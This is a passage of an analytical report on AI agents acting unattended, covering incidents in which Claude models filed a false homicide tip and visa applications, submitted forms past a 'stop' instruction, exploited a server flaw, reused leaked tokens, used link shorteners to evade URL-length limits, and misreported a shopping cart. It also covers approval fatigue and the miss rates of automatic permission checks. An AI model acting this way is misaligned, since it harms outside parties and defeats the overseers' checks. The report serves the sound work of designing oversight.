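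The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's account of the test instructions, which told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms, and a false tip destroys nothing, so Haiku could send one without breaking the rules as written. Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes would have covered the tip, because they treat content that reaches an outsider as irreversible, however harmless it looks.

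### Twenty visa applications

The US State Department identified another case itself. A model that Anthropic was testing submitted 19 applications for temporary visas in August 2025 and one more in May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), an opinion piece that cites a department official. A department spokesman told reporters that the department did not process the applications because all 20 were incomplete, NDTV Profit reports.

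Here too, the receiving office happened to have a filter, since it does not process unfinished applications. A complete application in an invented name might have taken up an official's time, and one in a real person's name could have left that person with a record they had to explain.

Anthropic describes a similar mistake in its report but doesn't name the agency. An unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model then found the real form and submitted it to the agency.

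### "Stop before the final submission"

Search Engine Journal describes the case most relevant to approval rules in one sentence. Anthropic had asked Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but Haiku submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. According to Anderson, the forms were on a government website that Anthropic did not identify, so they may or may not be among the 20 visa applications.

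A person filling in a long web form has the same difficulty. On many sites, the button at the bottom of the last page opens a summary, and a second button files the form. On others, an identical-looking button files the form immediately. The person can tell which kind it is only after clicking. Anthropic's instruction therefore told Haiku to stop at a point that it could identify for certain only by going past it.

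In this case, Haiku seems to have seen that the rule applied and meant to follow it on the next page, whereas OpenAI's confirmation tests mainly look for failures in which the agent doesn't see that a rule applies. Better training in when to ask wouldn't fully solve this problem, since the missing information was on the website. The same thing could happen with any human checkpoint that a developer describes in words, such as "ask me before you place the order", if the shop has a one-click checkout.

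The safer instruction is to stop after filling in the last field, without pressing any buttons. That works for a single-page form, but on a form with several pages the agent has to press "Continue" to reach the next page, and it may not know which page is the last.

A browser that held back every request that sends data would stop a form's final submission, but it would often stop the earlier pages too, because many multi-page forms send each page's answers separately. A user who had completed the form once under supervision could approve the early pages in advance, at least until the site changed its design.

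An agent can stop in the right place during an overnight run and still lose the completed form if the website ends the session or the page loses what the agent typed before morning. The agent should therefore also save the answers somewhere else so that the user can enter them again.

It is unclear from the published accounts whether Haiku's repeated submissions came from separate runs. If they did, each run began with no memory of the last and could make the same mistake. A scheduled task works in much the same way unless it keeps notes, so a task that misread a button could file a duplicate every night until somebody looked.

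### Ways round a restriction

Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the server that returned any file requested, read the script's code, found a flaw, and used the flaw to run commands and finish its calculation.

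Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Claude Mythos 5 had to work out where a photograph was taken. It tried to check a local government's property map but couldn't click through the page as a person would, so it found access tokens in a settings file that the site sends to every browser and used them to query the map's server directly. In another case, Mythos 5 was doing a statistics task for an Anthropic researcher when it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and pulled data that visitors were supposed to pay for.

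Several models also used free link shorteners. Anthropic limits the length of the web addresses that some of its tools will open, to block things such as injection attacks, and a shortener can bring a long address under that limit.

Unattended agents in logged-in accounts depend on the same sort of limit, which can fail. Anthropic limited the length of web addresses as a stand-in for what they could do, and the models used link shorteners to meet the limit while defeating its purpose. A restriction that the service itself enforces, such as refusing every request to send from a read-only connection, is harder to get around this way. But even a server's own controls fail if it gives a working token to every visitor, as in the property map case.

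Nobody attacked the agents in these cases. Search Engine Journal notes that many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. Impossible tasks are fairly common in ordinary use. For example, a user might ask an agent to download an invoice that the portal has removed, then leave the agent running overnight.

### How long it took to notice

| Action | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told the people affected |
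|---|---|---|---|
| First 19 visa applications | August 2025 | Late September 2026 | 8 October 2026 |
| First break-in during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | April 2026 | July 2026 | By the end of July, for two of the three organisations |
| Last visa application | May 2026 | Late September 2026 | 8 October 2026 |
| False homicide tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 7 October 2026 |

Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it, according to the dates in the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The first visa applications went unreported for about 14 months.

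The people affected did no better at noticing. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the three organisations Claude models broke into during the cybersecurity tests had not detected the activity themselves. The Philadelphia police had the false tip on file throughout. An agent in a user's account would be even harder to notice from outside, because its requests look like the account holder's own.

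Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Members of Congress noted this timing in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, and argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The false tip was five days old when the search began, but Anthropic started with its cybersecurity tests, then looked for equally serious incidents elsewhere, and only then turned to milder cases.

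Delay makes recovery harder because the means of undoing an action expire. If an agent deletes a folder of email and the mailbox empties its trash after 30 days, the user can restore everything with a few clicks during that time. If the user discovers the mistake on day 72, the deletion is irreversible. Refund periods and old versions of documents expire in the same way. A developer that lets agents take restorable actions unattended should therefore compare how long the website keeps the earlier state with how long the user is likely to take to discover a mistake. An action is safely restorable only if the first period is longer, with some margin.

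Anthropic could find its old cases only because it had kept the transcripts. Home users have their conversation history unless they have deleted it, but they have far less reason to search it for problems that nobody has reported.

After the discoveries, Anthropic stopped the test that had produced the tip. It also cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It built software to detect and block these actions, and the software stopped every reported case it was tried on, but this was a weak test because Anthropic had built it with those cases in mind. Search Engine Journal notes that the report announces no change to web access in Claude's customer products. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic began previewing Claude Duet, which works in customers' own accounts. Duet has approval cards, which the test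 models lacked, but submitting a web form doesn't clearly fall under any of the actions that need one.

### Cases without a count

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these incidents, because nobody has published the number of runs that went well. One tip sent to a police tip line would be weak evidence about the risk of any single task if Claude had filled in forms on a million random pages, but much stronger evidence if it had visited only a few hundred. The UK AI Security Institute did report the total number of runs in its cybersecurity tests, with unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, but the agents in those tests were doing hacking challenges, not errands for a user.

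The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic plans to disclose more as it scans more transcripts, so a rising count this winter might reflect only a longer search. A company that doesn't keep or read transcripts will have nothing to report and may look safer than one that does. News coverage is also selective. The homicide tip made headlines across the United States, while most stories gave only a sentence to the link shorteners, which may matter more for the design of safeguards.

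Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how often agents responded properly to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real situations. All six models they studied did worse in the evaluations, whereas earlier concerns were mostly that a model would be more careful if it suspected a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken idea of the evaluation's purpose.

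In a further experiment, telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation improved its performance substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose made its performance worse. For example, a model that treats a blocked page as a test of its resourcefulness might keep trying to get past it. If something similar happened in Anthropic's evaluations, the cases there overstate how often Claude would ignore a restriction for an ordinary customer. However, the finding concerns OpenAI's evaluations, and the researchers chose which situations counted as comparable. The Hatch cases also came from employees using an agent for everyday errands, so bad behaviour is not confined to artificial tests.

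### The demand that companies notify people

On the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which oversees AI development and safety, warned AI companies that they must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. NDTV Profit reports that officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify the parties affected. The force described Anthropic's cases as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", which is much harsher than the company's own account.

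The statement called notification "not optional", but PJ Media points out that it named no penalty for a company that stays silent. The agreement that AI companies signed with the president in September was voluntary. Existing law may not cover a false police tip from an AI either. Pennsylvania makes it a misdemeanour to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none, but the statute refers to "a person", as Axadle's *Anthropic Discloses Fake Police Tip Among New Rogue AI Incidents* observes. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

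Prompt notice would have helped in most of the cases in the table, at least by letting each office check its records sooner. An order to repair all harm is harder to carry out, because some of the harm an agent does can't be repaired.

The demand fits a company's own tests best, because the company runs the agent and holds the transcript. With a customer's agent, the company may see that an email went out but would have to learn from the customer that it went to the wrong client. If the agent sent the email overnight and reported the task as complete, the client may well notice the mistake before the customer does.

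## How people approve requests, and what happens when nobody is there

A confirmation request prevents a mistake only if somebody reads it, sees what is wrong and refuses. The fullest records of how people answer these requests come from programmers who use Anthropic's Claude Code, which by default used to ask before running a command or changing a file. A long session could involve dozens of requests or more.

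### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%, which it takes as a sign that many people click through by reflex.

A high approval rate alone can't show that users approve requests carelessly. If 97 of every 100 requests are for harmless commands, a perfectly careful user approves 97%. The relevant measure is the share of bad requests that people refuse, but ordinary usage records don't contain it because nobody has marked which requests were bad.

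Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of single requests, so the same people do say no when they have something to judge. But a programmer may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, and they have little reason to reject a request to list the files in a folder.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. About 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. In 80 of the 290 user reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the user had let actions through automatically, often to escape hundreds of questions per session. Software professionals interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping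 review when they were short of time. A long run of approvals is therefore weak evidence that someone trusts the agent, and developers shouldn't treat it as permission to stop asking.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have switched from checking each step to monitoring the work overall, which is reasonable only while they are there to step in.

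### Do people catch the error?

In a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, Anthropic measured how often people refuse a dangerous command. Partway through a coding session, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working on projects that weren't their own, so they had less to lose than someone whose own files were at risk. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts may also have been hastier from the start. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing the prompts. Real users may well do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do several times better for the prompts to offer much protection.

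*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds a similar drift among people who review agent-written code. Of the reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65% approved more and 35% approved less. The effort they put into their comments suggests habit more than well-founded trust in the agent.

The studies of browser agents are small. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a browser agent that lists its steps and asks before irreversible actions. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six runs, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. In another task, the agent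 logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held two. The participant believed the log.

In the next study, participants returned to finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was right. They recognised wrong answers between 39% and 65% of the time, depending on how the screen summarised the work. Accuracy was lowest with a flowchart of the agent's steps and highest with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though each format had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. A user would accept the electrician's invoice for the same reason, since opening the email, finding a figure and paying it is the right process.

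The researchers then built and tested an improved display. People found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident than before. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports the same overconfidence in 36 people supervising a coding agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports on the participants closest to ordinary account holders, 113 people without a software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, another had an automatic reviewer, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

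Participants with standing rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions, about 40%. Of the 245 such actions in their group, 148 went through, and participants had approved 133 of those when asked. The differences Yan reports imply that people asked to approve each action blocked roughly 60%, and the automatic reviewer 54%.

Sixty per cent is far above the testers' 13.6%. Yan's participants saw at most 18 requests, in plain language, and had no other work waiting. They may also have wanted some of the extra actions, so not every approval was necessarily an oversight.

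### From catch rate to remaining errors

A rough calculation shows how much the catch rate matters. OpenAI counted five hard-to-undo errors per 100 tasks in an early version of Operator, and Operator's confirmation recall is 92%. If every such error passes through an action that needs a confirmation, and the user catches a share *c* of the errors put in front of them, then 5 × (1 − 0.92*c*) errors remain per 100 tasks.

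| Share the user catches (*c*) | Errors left per 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| 1, a user who misses nothing | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.136, Anthropic's testers overall | 4.4 |
| 0.05, the same testers after 50 prompts | 4.8 |

The inputs for the agent date from early 2025 and are only illustrative, since current agents make fewer of these errors. The last two rows also use a catch rate from programming.

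The formula still shows which improvement would help most. With *c* at 0.5, an agent that never forgot to ask would cut errors from 2.7 to 2.5. Raising *c* to 0.75 instead would cut them to about 1.6. Developers publish recall, which is already high, but hardly ever publish how often their customers catch a mistake.

### Letting a program decide

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with an automatic check, which Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Actions that can't change anything run immediately, as do edits to files inside the project, because the programmer can review those later in the version history. A separate model judges every other action. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the model to approve an action, and removes whatever the agent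 has read so that hidden instructions on a web page can't reach the model. The model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks the action, it reconsiders with written reasoning.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | Overreaching actions let through (52 real ones) | Data leaks let through (1,000 artificial ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
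| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The usually quoted figures, 0.4% and 17%, are therefore accurate, but they come from narrow samples. The harmless actions all came from Anthropic's own employees. The 17% is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both figures as rates on production traffic, but Anthropic picked the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

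In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but then treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise overwriting a project's shared history. Ji and colleagues independently tested the check on tasks where the authorisation was deliberately ambiguous, since this kind of misreading is most likely there.

The check is much better than a tired person at catching obvious dangers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands that Anthropic's testers saw (89%) and allowed only six that a tester had refused. In Yan's study, where the doubtful actions were subtler and the people were less tired, the automatic reviewer did no better than people who answered every request. The two results are compatible, and an agent working overnight in a mailbox is more likely to make the subtle kind of error.

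The check can also miss damage caused by doing exactly what the user asked. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such cases. In one, auto mode allowed Claude Code to run a deployment tool at the user's request, but the tool also overwrote the project's source code. In the other, a database update that the user had requested also dropped three tables. The paper's remedy is to run the command in an isolated copy first and show the approver what changed. This works for files, but nobody can test a payment on a copy of the electrician's website.

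### Do the figures carry over to browsers?

Claude in Chrome also has an automatic check, but Anthropic gives no error rates for it. There are good reasons not to apply Claude Code's rates to it. The text of a command shows much of what it will do, whereas a browser action may be just a click at a point on the screen. A check that couldn't see the page couldn't tell "Send" from "Save draft". If the browser check does see the page, it is exposed to any hostile text there. A mailbox also lacks the version history that makes it safe to exempt ordinary edits from Claude Code's check.

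In one test that did involve a browser, the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The firm used its own simple browser connection rather than Anthropic's extension. Without the check, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all of the protection came from the models. The test also covered only attacks, so it did not measure how often the check would stop an honest mistake.

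The invoice is one of these mistakes. The Indian Express reports that Claude Duet uses the same check as Claude Code for actions that don't need an approval card. If the check in Claude Duet also excludes everything the agent has read, it is made without the invoice, using the user's request to pay a bill and the agent's planned payment to the right electrician.

### Four responses to an absent user

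When an agent would normally ask for approval and nobody answers, it can wait, skip the step, hand the decision to an automatic check, or proceed. The second column uses the same illustrative numbers as before, and the third row assumes that a check on every action would miss 17% of errors, as in Claude Code.

| Response | Errors per 100 tasks before the user returns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.4 | The task stalls |
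| Skip the step | 0.4 | The task ends incomplete |
| Automatic check | 0.85 | Some errors get through |
| Proceed | 5 | All of them get through |

If an agent waits for approval overnight, as Duet does with its approval cards, it blocks every mistaken action it asks about, but also every correct one. Meanwhile, the login may expire or the price may change. The user still has to notice the mistakes later, and a user who wakes up to 50 requests is in the situation in which Anthropic's testers did worst. Long jobs suffer most, because Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*. An agent can reduce the disruption by finishing whatever doesn't depend on the answers and then asking its questions together, as some Magentic-UI participants requested.

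Skipping a step works when the other steps don't depend on it. An agent that answers nine emails and leaves the tenth for the morning has still done most of its job. But if it skips the payment to the electrician and still archives the invoice, the user may never find out that the bill is unpaid. The agent also has to treat a lack of reply as a refusal. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala recalls testing an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant gave up on the request and tried to grant the access itself.

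An automated check lets the agent continue without waiting for a person's approval, but a person may still have to step in. Claude Code's check stops the agent and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the program is running without a screen on which to ask, it ends the run. That protects the account from an agent that keeps trying blocked actions, but, like a limit on steps, it can leave a task half done. False alarms alone would rarely end a run. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a run of 100 harmless checked actions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong block, but the agent usually finds another way.

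Proceeding without approval adds no delay but does nothing to reduce the agent's errors, so it suits only harmless actions that can be undone, such as moving an email to another folder.

A user could also set standing rules before leaving, like those in Yan's study. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and an agent that asks at night has to wait for an answer. Software that offers an "ask" rule should make the user choose what happens if no answer comes.

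### What a good request looks like

Approval requests should be rare. Anthropic cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% with a sandbox, where the agent can change files freely but has no network access unless the user grants it. A browser agent needs network access to work, but it could save replies as drafts and ask the user to approve them all at once.

The request should show the exact action and its effect. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For an email, Mistral tells users to check the recipients, subject, content and destination, so the request should show all four. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action. Even a complete request can mislead, as Duet's accurate card for the electrician's payment would. If the card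 also showed the invoice line the agent took the figure from, with the words "total for the year", the user could notice the error. The Magentic-UI studies partly support this, since participants valued seeing the agent's assumptions, but the final display did not make them more accurate.

The agent must not be able to approve its own requests, as it could if the approval button were on a page it controls. For risky actions, Vuppala recommends requiring proof that the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or a tap on the user's phone. The user also has to know that the request is genuine. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's warning that attackers could imitate Duet's password forms, and an emailed approval request would be just as easy to fake.

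A request should expire, and so should an approval that the agent hasn't used. In Vuppala's design, an approval covers one named action on one named item, and the receiving system accepts it only once, even if the agent resends the request after a failed connection. Changing any detail requires a new approval, and the system checks that the facts behind the approval still hold before it acts. Likewise, an agent that asked at one in the morning and gets its answer at eight should reload the electrician's page before it pays, because the user may already have paid the bill. Mistral warns that pressing stop may be too late once an action has reached the outside system, and that users should consider the action done at that point.
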